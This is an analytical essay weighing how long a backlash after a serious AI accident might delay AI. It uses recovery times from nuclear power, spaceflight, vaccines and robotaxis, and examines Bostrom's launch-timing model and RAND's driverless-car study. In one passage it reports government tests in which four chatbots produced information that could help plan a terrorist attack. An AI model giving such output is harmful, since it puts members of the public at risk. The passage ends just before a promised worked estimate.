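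Opponents of AI also want more than delay. Most of them fear the harm AI could do, and rushed development makes that harm more likely. A backlash would delay AI only after developers had built a system dangerous enough to cause a serious accident, and the delay might do little good even then. Commenters on the LessWrong post worry that Congress would accidentally outlaw promising safety work, or that new projects would start in other countries or in secret. One thinks an accident would probably postpone AGI a little but lower the chance that it turns out safe. Hoping for a serious accident also means hoping that other people lose their savings or their lives.

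### Backlash without an accident

Some hostility to AI has nothing to do with accidents, as when people worry about their jobs or object to a data centre near their homes. Fear of a future attack can be enough for politicians to act. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) describes covert government tests in which four leading chatbots produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack. Senator Maggie Hassan responded by planning hearings.

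This hostility affects the comparison only if it would slow AI by different amounts on the two paths. If rapid job losses on the fast path raised the chance of a two-year slowdown from 30% to 50%, they would add 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 years of expected delay to that path, and caution's advantage in the original example would grow from 0.2 years to 0.6. Speed could also reduce hostility if people saw valuable medical benefits sooner, and the adjustment would then favour the fast path.

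Existing hostility can also strengthen the reaction to an accident. If hostility raised the trigger chance from 0.6 to 0.8, caution would prevent an expected 1.6 years of setback instead of 1.2. But hostility that has already produced restrictions leaves less progress for an accident to interrupt. If laws protecting jobs had already halved the speed of AI development, a complete four-year halt after an accident would set development back by only two years of normal progress.

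## Choosing a recovery time from past accidents

The setbacks of one and eight years in the earlier examples were illustrative. Past accidents can provide better figures, but these vary so widely that an analyst who relies on one famous case largely determines the result by choosing it. American regulators let Boeing's 737 MAX fly again 20 months after grounding it. After the accident at Three Mile Island, 33 years passed before they next approved construction of a nuclear reactor.

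### Three marks of recovery

Estimates of recovery time vary partly because they measure different things. Recovery can mean that a technology returns to service, to its earlier growth rate, or to the level it would have reached without the accident.

Suppose a country has 100 power plants of a new kind and adds ten a year. After an accident it builds none for two years, then five a year for four years, then ten a year again. Construction restarts after two years and returns to its earlier rate after six. By then the country has 120 plants instead of 160. Without the accident it would have had 120 by the second year, so it is four years behind, and it will stay four years behind if it keeps building ten a year. If it built 15 a year instead, it would catch up in another eight years, 14 years after the accident.

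The same accident therefore has recovery times of two, six and 14 years, and none of them is the setback length, which is the gap in time between the actual path and the path without the accident. The accident adds four years to the wait for the 120th plant but none to the wait for the 240th. Only a comparison with the third mark captures the whole delay, but nobody can observe the path without the accident. Return to service is the easiest figure to misuse because anyone can look up its date.

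### Recovery times on record

The dates below for spacecraft, aircraft, medicine and robotaxis are the commonly reported ones, and they are worth checking against NASA's and the regulators' records before using them in a real estimate.

| Accident | Return to service | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, January 1986 | 2 years 8 months | The Shuttle never again flew nine times in a year, as it had in 1985 |
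| Loss of the Space Shuttle *Columbia*, February 2003 | 2 years 6 months | NASA retired the fleet in 2011 |
| Second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, March 2019 | 1 year 8 months in the United States, almost 4 years in China | Airlines used other aircraft in the meantime |
| Jesse Gelsinger's death in a gene-therapy trial, September 1999 | Trials elsewhere continued | The first American approval of a gene therapy came in 2017 |
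| Withdrawal of the first American rotavirus vaccine, October 1999 | 6 years 4 months, with a different vaccine | American infants had no rotavirus vaccine in between |
| Injury of a pedestrian by a Cruise robotaxi, October 2023 | Cruise never resumed driverless rides for passengers | Its rival Waymo kept expanding |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | About 6 years for the undamaged reactor on the site | 33 years until the next permission to build a reactor |
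| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Engineers upgraded the other reactors of the same design | Growth in democracies has not recovered |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | 12 of Japan's 54 reactors were running by February 2024 | Germany closed all its reactors |

A recovery time can overstate or understate the delay an accident causes. The grounding of the 737 MAX delayed hardly any passengers, since airlines had other planes. The Shuttle returned to space within three years of each accident but never regained its earlier pace, so its recovery times understate the delay.

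The rotavirus vaccine is the case in the table that comes closest to a direct measurement of a setback. It protected infants against a severe form of diarrhoea, and its maker withdrew it because it occasionally caused a blocked bowel. American infants then had no rotavirus vaccine for more than six years. The accident also slowed the replacements, because their makers had to test them on more than 60,000 infants to rule out the same rare complication.

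A recovery time is much harder to estimate from gene therapy. Eighteen years passed between Gelsinger's death and the first American approval of a gene therapy, but researchers in 1999 did not yet have reliable ways of delivering genes into cells, and a few years later several children in a French trial developed leukaemia. Approval might have taken most of those 18 years even if Gelsinger had not died.

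The recovery time after an accident depends on whether it is measured for one company or for everyone who wants the service, as Cruise's accident in San Francisco shows. Cruise's setback was permanent, because General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. But people who wanted a driverless taxi had only a short setback, and Waymo kept carrying passengers in San Francisco.

Some other well-known cases are less useful. The Comet, the first jet airliner, stopped flying in 1954 after a series of crashes and returned in a new version in 1958, just as its American rivals were entering service. Thalidomide left the market in 1961 after causing severe birth defects, and American regulators approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, although no accident had occurred.

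### How much of nuclear power's decline did the accidents cause?

People who warn of a backlash against AI cite nuclear power more than any other case. The Just Security commentary links Three Mile Island to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, and says that after Chernobyl countries were over 90% less likely to build nuclear plants than before. Those percentages measure the delay from the accidents only if construction would otherwise have continued at the same pace.

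Nuclear construction in the United States probably would not have continued to grow even without the Three Mile Island accident. Koomey and Hultman (2011) point out in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that American utilities ordered their last reactor in 1978, the year before the accident, and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40% of all cancellations came before 1979.

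Utilities had good reasons besides the accident to stop ordering reactors. Demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but by only about 3% after the oil shocks. Utilities usually want 15 to 20% more capacity than peak demand requires, and by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which made it very expensive to borrow for a plant that would earn nothing for years. Builders had also started many reactors with as little as a tenth of the design finished. Koomey and Hultman accept that the accident delayed some reactors and made them more expensive, but conclude that these other causes together did more to prevent new orders. France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays, without a comparable accident.

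In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (2024), Poberejsky and Gex put far more of the blame on Three Mile Island. They respond to the 40% figure, repeated in Hultman and Koomey's *Three Mile Island* (2013), by looking at reactors already under construction. Utilities had abandoned only three of those before the accident, but they abandoned 32 between 1980 and 1984. American regulators had issued about 11 construction permits a year since the mid-1960s, with a peak of 23 in 1974. After 1979 they issued none until 2012, when they licensed two reactors in Georgia.

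Poberejsky and Gex estimate what would have happened without the accident by comparing the United States with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble it before the accident. The comparison suggests that the country could have had 200 more reactors today, on top of the 93 it had in 2023. But a mix of other countries cannot easily reproduce conditions specific to the United States, such as a 1978 law that exposed utilities to competition from independent power producers. The wave of cancellations also coincided with the highest interest rates, so the accident and the rates could each explain its timing.

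They found that patents for obtaining energy from radioactive sources fell from about 250 a year before the accident to about 30 in 1980, and did not return to the earlier level until 2020. The fall was steep in every country with many such patents, so American regulation can hardly have been the only cause. Patents for radiation protection nearly tripled around the same time. A scare can evidently move researchers from one problem to another, and in AI it might move them from capability to safety.

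#### Measuring the gap

*Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) calculates what the world lost when nuclear power stalled, whatever the cause. It uses the learning rate, the percentage by which construction costs fall each time total capacity doubles. Across seven countries that had built 58% of the world's power reactors, the early learning rate was 24%. The trend then reversed. In the United States, the rate fell from 23% to −94%, so costs nearly doubled with each doubling of capacity. The reversal began in the late 1960s, about a decade before Three Mile Island.

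Lang then extends the earlier trends to 2015. In a "Linear" scenario, the world continues to add 30 gigawatts of nuclear capacity a year, its average in the mid-1980s. In an "Accelerating" scenario, construction keeps speeding up as it did from 1960 to 1976. By replacing coal and gas, whose pollution kills people, the extra nuclear power would have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths. The published version, *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates; Disruption and Global Benefits Forgone*, estimates that 273,000 deaths could have been avoided in 2015 alone in the Linear scenario and 540,000 in the Accelerating scenario. Lang concedes that the larger figure depends on an unlikely scenario, in which nuclear power replaces all coal generation while electricity demand stays the same.

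These figures also give a rough estimate of the delay, which was about 25 years by 2015 and still growing. The world had 253 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 1985 and 383 in 2015. If it had added 30 gigawatts a year and closed no plants, it would have reached 383 gigawatts in about 1990.

But 25 years is the total delay from all causes, and Lang deliberately leaves those causes to other researchers. If accidents caused half of the delay, they set nuclear power back about 12 years, or about six if they caused a quarter. Koomey and Hultman's conclusion implies that accidents caused less than half, at least in the United States, while Poberejsky and Gex would put the share much higher. An analyst using nuclear power as a case should try several shares.

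#### Chernobyl and the coal industry

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), compares the growth in operating reactors before and after Chernobyl in 34 countries. In its simplest calculation, after the accident each country added 0.3 fewer reactors per year. Over 34 countries and 38 years, that comes to 389 fewer reactors. They estimate that the extra air pollution caused the loss of 318 million years of life, a figure they say "should not be interpreted literally".

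Decisions made after Chernobyl not to build reactors cannot explain why openings fell at once. Poberejsky and Gex find that a reactor takes about seven and a half years on average from the start of construction to commercial operation, so most reactors due to open in 1987 would have been started in about 1979. Delays to unfinished reactors could explain part of the fall, and an earlier version of their paper, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, finds that construction delays in democracies drove the slowdown. Even so, if we simply compare openings before and after Chernobyl, we will attribute to the accident some of the fall that happened because utilities had stopped placing orders in the 1970s.

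Europe shows the same lag. Nuclear power still supplied about a third of its electricity in 1990, four years after the Chernobyl accident, and supplies about 15% now, according to Fortune's *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran war pushes world toward nuclear again* (2026).

Makarin and colleagues are more convincing on how a backlash lasts. Chernobyl gave nuclear power's competitors an argument, and they kept using it after the first shock had passed. In the United States, donations from fossil-fuel companies were associated with votes against nuclear power in Congress after the accident, but not before. Newspapers that carried more fossil-fuel advertising also printed more articles against nuclear power. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to make far more speeches against it than their colleagues did, but only in 1987, as a general election approached.

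#### After Fukushima

Fukushima is the easiest of the three accidents to connect to what followed. Within three days, Germany cancelled plans to extend the lives of its reactors. Within about a year, Japan had suspended all of its reactors, which had supplied around 30% of the country's electricity. Poberejsky and Gex cite a study that attributes about 4,500 deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014 to the higher electricity prices.

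Even here, the end of a suspension can be a poor guide to growth. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019, according to Physics Today's *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close*, which lists cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand among the reasons for America's shrinking nuclear capacity. Measured by the end of its suspension, the reactor recovered in about six years, but the American nuclear industry hardly grew again.

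### The accidents people forget

A list of past accidents made from memory contains too many long setbacks, because the best-known accidents are the ones that crippled an industry. This error is called selection bias.

Suppose 20 accidents each slow a technology, 16 of them for one year and four for 20 years. The average setback is (16 × 1 + 4 × 20) ÷ 20, or 4.8 years. If people remember all four long setbacks but only two of the short ones, the average of those they remember is (2 × 1 + 4 × 20) ÷ 6, or 13.7 years. That is almost three times the true average, even if people remember the length of each of those setbacks correctly.

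Many of the forgotten cases are airliner crashes. Lang notes that American passenger-miles rose 19-fold between 1960 and 2013, while deaths per passenger-mile fell by a factor of about 1,000. Airliners crashed often enough in those decades to give any opponent of flying plenty of examples, yet people kept buying tickets and engineers kept learning from the crashes.

The remedy is to choose accidents by a rule that does not depend on their aftermath. The rule might cover every airliner crash in a given decade that killed more than 100 people, or every vaccine that a regulator suspended for safety reasons. Accidents that caused no slowdown should stay on the list because they lower the estimated chance that an accident triggers one. The average setback length should include only the accidents that caused a slowdown.

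A list can also leave out the worst cases. Cruise has no recovery time, so it would be missing from a table of completed recoveries. Most of Japan's reactors had still not restarted 13 years after Fukushima, so their entry should be "at least 13 years". An analyst who drops unfinished setbacks, or treats them as if they had just ended, will underestimate the average recovery time.

### Which cases resemble AI

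A large sample of accidents is of little use if none resembles an accident with AI. Analysts may notice mainly the similarities that support the backlash they already expect, such as similarities to nuclear power if they expect a long one or to aviation if they expect a short one. It helps to write down which features make an accident comparable before looking up any recovery times.

How quickly an industry recovers depends a good deal on how long its product takes to build. Demand for a seven-year reactor project can disappear while regulators rewrite the rules, and skilled builders can leave the industry before the next order. Developers train an AI model in months and can change a running service within days. A ban should therefore do less lasting damage to AI than a ban of the same length would do to nuclear power, although data centres take longer to build than models take to train.

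Users would notice at once if AI stopped, whereas few people missed the reactors that utilities never built. Voters could also turn against nuclear power without giving up electricity, because coal plants supplied it instead. Doctors who lost AI could go back to older methods, but people waiting for a cure that only AI could find would have no substitute.

Other features point toward a longer setback. A commenter on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* suggests that the public believes a nuclear meltdown should never happen, and predicts the same attitude to an accident with advanced AI. Another commenter compares reactors with strong encryption, which teenagers have kept using in places where governments banned it. Regulation would have as little effect on an AI that anyone could build on an old laptop, but it could hold back the most advanced systems as effectively as it held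 back reactors if they need specialised hardware that only large companies can afford.

The history of coal shows that some groups can gain from prolonging fear after an accident, which analogies usually omit. No single industry competes with AI as coal competed with nuclear power, but AI threatens many people's jobs, and a union could use an accident to protect its members, much as the British miners did.

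On balance, AI looks somewhat easier to restart than nuclear power and much easier to restrict than cars, though another analyst could reasonably weigh the features differently. The sample should include nuclear power as one possible outcome, along with other cases.

### Why the average matters more than the typical case

Even a good sample of past accidents can give the wrong expected delay if the analyst uses the median setback length. Expected delay depends on the mean, which a few very long setbacks can raise far above the median.

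A lognormal distribution describes this pattern well. It is a distribution in which the logarithm of the length follows the familiar bell curve, so that lengths cannot fall below zero but can occasionally be very large. It has two parameters, the median and a measure of spread called sigma. Suppose the median is 1.5 years and sigma is 1.2. About two thirds of setbacks then last between five months and five years. The mean is

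median × e^(sigma² ÷ 2) = 1.5 × e^0.72 = 3.1 years

The mean setback is twice as long as the median, and almost three quarters of setbacks are shorter than the mean. About 6% last longer than ten years, but those account for about 35% of all the years lost.

This difference changes how much caution must reduce risk to make up for the delay it causes. The *setback probability* is the accident probability multiplied by the trigger chance, or a × q. A caution delay of one year breaks even when it lowers the setback probability by 1 ÷ L. That is 67 percentage points with the median of 1.5 years, which is close to impossible, and 32 points with the correct figure of 3.1 years, which is still a lot.

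The spread is much harder to estimate than the median because the evidence for it comes from the rarest cases. If sigma were 1.5 instead of 1.2, the median would stay at 1.5 years but the mean would rise to 4.6 years. A dozen past accidents are too few to distinguish between the two values.

### Setbacks that last for decades

Discounting later benefits favours speed, because it shrinks a long setback by a larger proportion than a short delay. If the discount rate is r, a delay of L years counts as

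(1 − e^(−r·L)) ÷ r

years. At 3% a year, a 20-year setback counts as 15.0 years and a one-year delay as 0.985. Without discounting, a one-year caution delay breaks even against a 20-year setback when it lowers the setback probability by 1 ÷ 20, or five percentage points. With discounting it has to lower it by 0.985 ÷ 15.0, or about 6.6 points. (This ignores a small further discount on setbacks that come on top of the slowdown.)

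The effect is smaller for the original example's eight-year setback, which counts as 7.1 years. Caution still has the shorter expected delay, but its advantage falls from ten weeks to about six.

If society abandoned a technology for good, L would be infinite. Without discounting, the formula would then justify any delay that lowered the chance of abandonment even slightly. It would support postponing a cure by 50 years to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it, which is unreasonable. With a discount rate of 3%, a permanent loss counts as a delay of about 33 years (1 ÷ 0.03), so a one-year delay would have to lower the probability of that loss by about three percentage points to break even.

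That answer depends heavily on the rate. At 1% a year, a permanent loss counts as 100 years, and a reduction of one point is enough. Poberejsky and Gex describe a survey of nearly three thousand economists by Martin Weitzman, who recommended a rate that starts at 4% for the first five years, drops to 3% until year 25, and eventually reaches zero. On this schedule, a 20-year setback starting now would count as about 14.4 years, but a permanent loss would again be infinite because the rate ends at zero.

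Many people also object to discounting lives. A child who dies of malaria in 2050 loses as much as one who dies in 2030, and it is hard to see why the later death should count about half as much. An analyst who accepts this objection can cap the length of the setback instead of discounting. The natural cap is the time until people would get the same benefits another way. If ordinary medical research would find a cure 30 years after AI would have, then even abandoning AI completely would delay that cure by only 30 years. This calculation does not cover catastrophes that end the benefits altogether.

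Anyone who discounts should discount each possible setback before averaging. Suppose an accident is equally likely to cause no setback or one of 40 years. After discounting, the 40 years count as 23.3, so the average is 11.6 years. Discounting the 20-year average instead would give 15.0 years, which is too high.

### Choosing low, middle and high values

An analyst can turn all this into three values for the setback length by taking the steps in a fixed order:

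1. Define the kind of accident, using the same threshold of harm as for the accident probability and the trigger chance.
2. List every past accident that fits a stated rule, before looking up what followed.
3. For each one that slowed its technology, estimate the gap between the actual path and the path without the accident. Subtract any decline that was already under way, and mark unfinished setbacks as "at least" so many years.
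4. Give more weight to the cases that share the features of AI chosen in advance.
5. Set the low value so that one setback in ten would be shorter, the middle value so that half would be shorter, and the high value so that one in ten would be longer.
6. Calculate the mean, with a cap or a discount rate, and use it for the expected delay. Keep the low and high values to test the result.

Suppose the analyst settles on 0.3, 1.5 and 7 years. The low value allows for a quick repair, and the high one is close to the gap between the rotavirus vaccines. These are illustrative choices, but they fit the lognormal distribution above. Dividing the logarithm of the high value over the middle value by 1.28 gives the spread:

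sigma = ln(7 ÷ 1.5) ÷ 1.28 = 1.2

The mean is again 3.1 years, or 3.0 with a cap of 30 years.

Another analyst might accept the same middle value but think that one setback in ten would last longer than 20 years, as nuclear power's arguably did. Sigma then rises to 2.0 and the mean to 11.6 years, though much of that mean comes from setbacks lasting longer than a human lifetime. With the 30-year cap, the mean is 5.5 years. Although the two analysts disagree only about how often a setback would last as long as nuclear power's, a one-year caution delay would have to lower the setback probability by about 34 percentage points to break even for the first analyst and about 18 for the second.

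## Checking estimates of the benefits of speed for missing terms

Most people who argue about the pace of AI never estimate a setback length. They quote somebody's figure for the lives or the economic growth that speed would bring. The figure may be accurate and still cover only half of the comparison, so it helps to put five questions to it before using it:

1. Does it give the chance of a serious accident on both the fast and the cautious path?
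2. Does it count the setback if an accident leads to a backlash?
3. Does it count the direct harm, meaning the people an accident would hurt and the damage it would do?
4. Does it allow for a catastrophe that ends the benefits for good?
5. Does it convert earlier AI models into earlier benefits for people?

The table applies the questions to four claims about AI and to *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that estimated how many more people would die in crashes if driverless cars were held back until they were nearly perfect.

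| Claim | Accident chance on both paths | Setback | Direct harm | Permanent loss | Delivery of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Andreessen's manifesto (2023) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Collison's question to Amodei (2025) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Bostrom | Only for a fatal launch | No | Deaths only | Yes | No |
| *The Enemy of Good* | Deaths in ordinary crashes only | No | Yes | No | Yes |

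None of the five includes a setback after an accident. That alone does not make them wrong, because an author may leave a term out openly, or the term may be too small to matter.

### Declared omissions and misleading ones

Amodei's essay has almost as many gaps as Andreessen's manifesto, but Amodei acknowledges them. He explains at the start that he spends much of his time on AI's risks, and that here he wants to sketch a world in which everything goes right. His main medical forecast is that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He also allows for slow experiments, legally required trials and people's reluctance to change their habits, so he considers how discoveries reach patients. The essay estimates the benefits if no accident happens, so it is misleading only when somebody else quotes it as a prediction of when cures will come.

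The forecast is still useful for converting the length of a pause or ban into a delay in cures. If AI makes biology ten times faster, ordinary researchers working for a year without it still make the progress that AI would have made in about five weeks. A one-year pause therefore delays the cures by about 0.9 years, and an eight-year ban by about 7.2. Both delays shrink by a tenth, so the forecast, like a bigger benefit, favours neither path.

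Andreessen claims that any deceleration of AI will lead to deaths, but he omits Amodei's condition. A manifesto doesn't have to give accident probabilities, but the omission matters because his conclusion depends on it.

Collison's question was reasonable, but Amodei's answer, 9% growth instead of 10%, covered only how much growth caution would give up, not how much it would reduce the risk. Over ten years, an economy grows to 2.59 times its original size at 10% and 2.37 times at 9%. Suppose that a backlash would cut growth to 3% for the last five of those years on either path. If the chance of a backlash is 50% on the fast path, caution leaves the economy larger on average only if it lowers that chance to below about 23%. These inputs are illustrative, but without estimates like them, we can't tell from either man's remark which risk is greater.

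An economic model can include the danger of AI and still omit the delay that an accident and its backlash would cause. Bostrom summarizes one such model, from the economist Charles Jones's "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner can tolerate much more risk if the AI also lowers death rates. The model omits the delay because the danger it includes is extinction, which would leave nobody to restrict the technology afterwards.

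### Bostrom's timing model

In his paper, Bostrom calculates the harm from delay much more carefully. He looks for the launch date that gives people alive today the most expected years of life. His calculation leaves out future generations, so it treats extinction as far less bad than many philosophers think it is.

Without superintelligence, people in the model have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch, their death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives them about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen lives whenever

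(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The limit is about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

These limits do not show when to launch, because waiting can make the launch safer. Bostrom's formula for expected life-years with a launch after t years is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁

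The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the share of people still alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years of life that follow. The yearly death rates before and after the launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400, p₀ is the chance that an immediate launch would be fatal, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance.

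Suppose an immediate launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone and safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year. A year's wait lowers the risk by two percentage points. About 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes during that year, but a fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the wait deprives about 2% of the population of long lives. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best wait is only eight months.

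Bostrom gives the best waiting time for many other combinations, including these:

| Risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

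Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety work is slow but not hopeless. Fast safety work makes a long wait unnecessary, and when the work is very slow, the added safety rarely justifies the deaths that occur during the wait.

Other assumptions change the best wait moderately. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Adding an aversion to gambling with one's life raises it to 8.4.

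Bostrom then divides the time before launch into the years needed to build AGI and a pause before its release. He assumes that safety work goes fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until then. The rate jumps to 70% a year for the first few months after AGI arrives, then drops to 25% for a year and to much less after that. With a 20% initial risk, the best pause is about nine months. If developers could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, the best plan in Bostrom's model would be to reach it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

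No version of the model contains an accident from which people recover. In the closest variant, the world becomes more dangerous once AGI is possible, perhaps because of new bioweapons or a war, and the ordinary death rate doubles. This shortens the nine-month pause to less than four months. But the extra deaths in this variant do not lead anyone to restrict AI.

Bostrom discusses restrictions that last too long, but outside the model. He thinks a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. He presents this as a danger of campaigning for a pause, but a serious accident could create the same movement.

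His formula can also show what a setback would do, although he does not use it that way. With a 20% initial risk, an immediate launch gives people 1,120 expected years of life. If a backlash delayed the launch by eight years and also stopped safety research, they would have 924. If safety research continued and still removed a tenth of the risk each year, they would have 1,055. With a 50% initial risk and continued research, the setback would raise life expectancy from 700 years to 907, because eight years is close to the model's optimal delay of 9.4 years.

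Adding the missing setback to Bostrom's model therefore strengthens the case for caution when the risk of extinction is fairly low, or when a frightened public also stops the research that would lower that risk, but not in every case. The comparison of delays leaves out extinction, so it has to count every setback as a loss.

The model also assumes that death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds, which omits the step from superintelligence to treatment. If every treatment took ten years to reach patients, each launch date would lose about the same share of its value, so the best date would hardly change.

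Bostrom warns in his opening note that other important factors would affect the best timeline, and he concludes that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. Readers can still infer a policy from the paper. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

### RAND's study of driverless cars

The RAND study concerns a narrower technology, but it comes closest to comparing fast and cautious development, and it notes the missing term. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the study compared releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average American driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

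In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Kalra and Groves compared releasing the cars early with waiting, across 500 possible futures. Early release saved more lives in most of these futures over the short term and in all of them over the long term, partly because the cars improve by driving.

Two of the scenarios show the size of the effect. In the first, Americans can buy cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than a human driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80% of all miles driven. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, and the cars reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives.

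Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list the inputs a user must supply: traffic growth, the safety of ordinary cars, when and how widely automated cars are adopted, their effect on how much people travel, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them. The list omits the public's reaction to crashes. A user could represent public fear by entering slower adoption, but crashes in the model never slow adoption. According to a press report reposted by Consumer Watchdog, the model also leaves out terrorists who hack the cars and use them as weapons.

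Kalra acknowledged the gap, repeating to RAND her 2016 warning about a backlash and adding that a backlash might cause the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the right policy was probably somewhere between releasing cars that are slightly better than average and waiting for nearly perfect ones. The headline in Canadian Underwriter included the figure of hundreds of thousands of lives but left out her warning.

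#### Adding a backlash

RAND's totals are enough for a rough calculation of what a backlash would change. Assume that the number of lives saved each year grows steadily from zero after release. The total then grows with the square of time, so cars that are on the road for T of the 50 years save

1.1 million × (T ÷ 50)²

If a crash soon after release takes the cars off the road for 20 years and they then start again from the beginning, they have only 30 years left before 2070 and save 396,000 lives instead of 1.1 million. The table also includes a two-year wait, in which the cars follow the same path as in the early scenario but start in 2022. The chances of a backlash are illustrative.

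| Release date | Lives saved without a backlash | Chance of a 20-year backlash | Expected lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,100,000 | 30% | 889,000 |
| 2022 | 1,014,000 | 15% | 913,000 |
| 2040 | 580,000 | 0% | 580,000 |

RAND's conclusion about waiting until 2040 holds by a wide margin. Even if the later release carried no risk of a backlash, the risk after an early release would have to exceed 74% for the long wait to save more lives. If only years of delay counted, a 20-year wait could prevent more delay than it caused only if the setback lasted longer than 20 years. The threshold is lower when lives are counted because the cars released in 2040 are safer from the start and spread faster.

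But these inputs do not support immediate release over a short wait. Compared with immediate release, waiting two years leads to 86,000 more deaths if there is no backlash, but saves about 25,000 more lives once the backlash is included. To break even, the wait has to lower the chance of a backlash from 30% to about 19%. These results fit Kalra's guess that the best policy lies in between.

The results also depend heavily on the assumption that the backlash lasts 20 years. If it lasted only five, immediate release would save more lives than a two-year wait, even if the wait removed the risk completely. A 20-year halt to the whole industry looks pessimistic, since the 2023 Cruise accident ended Cruise's robotaxi service while Waymo's continued.

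It is also unclear whether safer cars would provoke much less anger. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) reports that Waymo claims 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Yet in a recent survey, only 13% of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving car, and 61% said they would be afraid to ride in one. The crash figure comes from Waymo itself, but if it is even roughly right, people trust the cars far less than their safety record warrants.

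The public may care more about who dies than about how many die. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a hypothetical case in which driverless cars reduce American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Few people would celebrate the 30,000 lives saved. A developer might therefore lower the chance of a backlash far more by using a two-year wait to prevent this kind of crash than by using it to reduce the average crash rate.

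### Omissions in arguments for caution

Arguments for caution usually include the accident and the setback, because caution is meant to prevent them. These arguments tend to leave out the delay from caution, the accidents that would happen despite caution, and the chance that an accident causes no setback.

One argument holds that a one-year slowdown is clearly worthwhile because, after Three Mile Island, 33 years passed before American regulators next approved a reactor. It compares one year with 33. If the probability of an accident on the fast path is 0.50, the expected setback is at most 16.5 years. If careful developers would still have an accident with a probability of 0.40, caution reduces the risk by only 0.10 and prevents at most 3.3 years of expected delay. And if only one serious accident in five led to a setback that long, caution would prevent 0.66 years, which is less than the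 one-year slowdown. These inputs are illustrative, and shorter setbacks would add something to the total, but three ordinary corrections have reduced the original figure by a factor of 50.

Kalra's warning about driverless cars has a similar gap. It gave neither a probability nor a length for the halt, and the calculation above shows that the answer depends on both. The Just Security commentary on AI's "Chernobyl moment" likewise links a disaster to restrictive laws without estimating how often disasters lead to them. Because it does not call for a slowdown, it needs much less proof than an argument for accepting a year's delay would.

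The delay from caution matters most when a proposal has no end date. Bostrom describes people who think that even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation would justify an indefinite moratorium. His formula implies that a delay of more than about 4.3 years would leave people alive today with a shorter life expectancy than an immediate launch would, even if waiting removed the entire 10% risk. Someone who also cares about future generations can accept a far longer wait, as Bostrom argued in 2003, but should then say so, because the case no longer rests on the interests of people alive now.

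In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty with no end date. By Bostrom's account, they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They consider extinction almost certain if anyone builds it soon, and on that assumption the missing end date is not much of a flaw. Bostrom's model supports their position in the extreme case. If the launch has a 99% chance of killing everyone and safety work achieves nothing, it is best never to launch. The dispute is then about the probability of extinction, and the delay from a backlash has little bearing on the dispute.

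Amodei's case for an extra year or two is more complete than most because he states how much delay he would accept. But he gives only a value for d, not for the other side of the inequality, because he does not estimate how much safer the extra time would make models or how likely a serious accident would be to delay the benefits. Andreessen's supporters could fairly ask him for those estimates if they also gave their own.

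## Running a full estimate and testing it

No published estimate includes every term of the comparison, so an analyst has to use judgement for some of them. The estimate below is for a slowdown that would delay AI's benefits by a year, and it uses only illustrative inputs.

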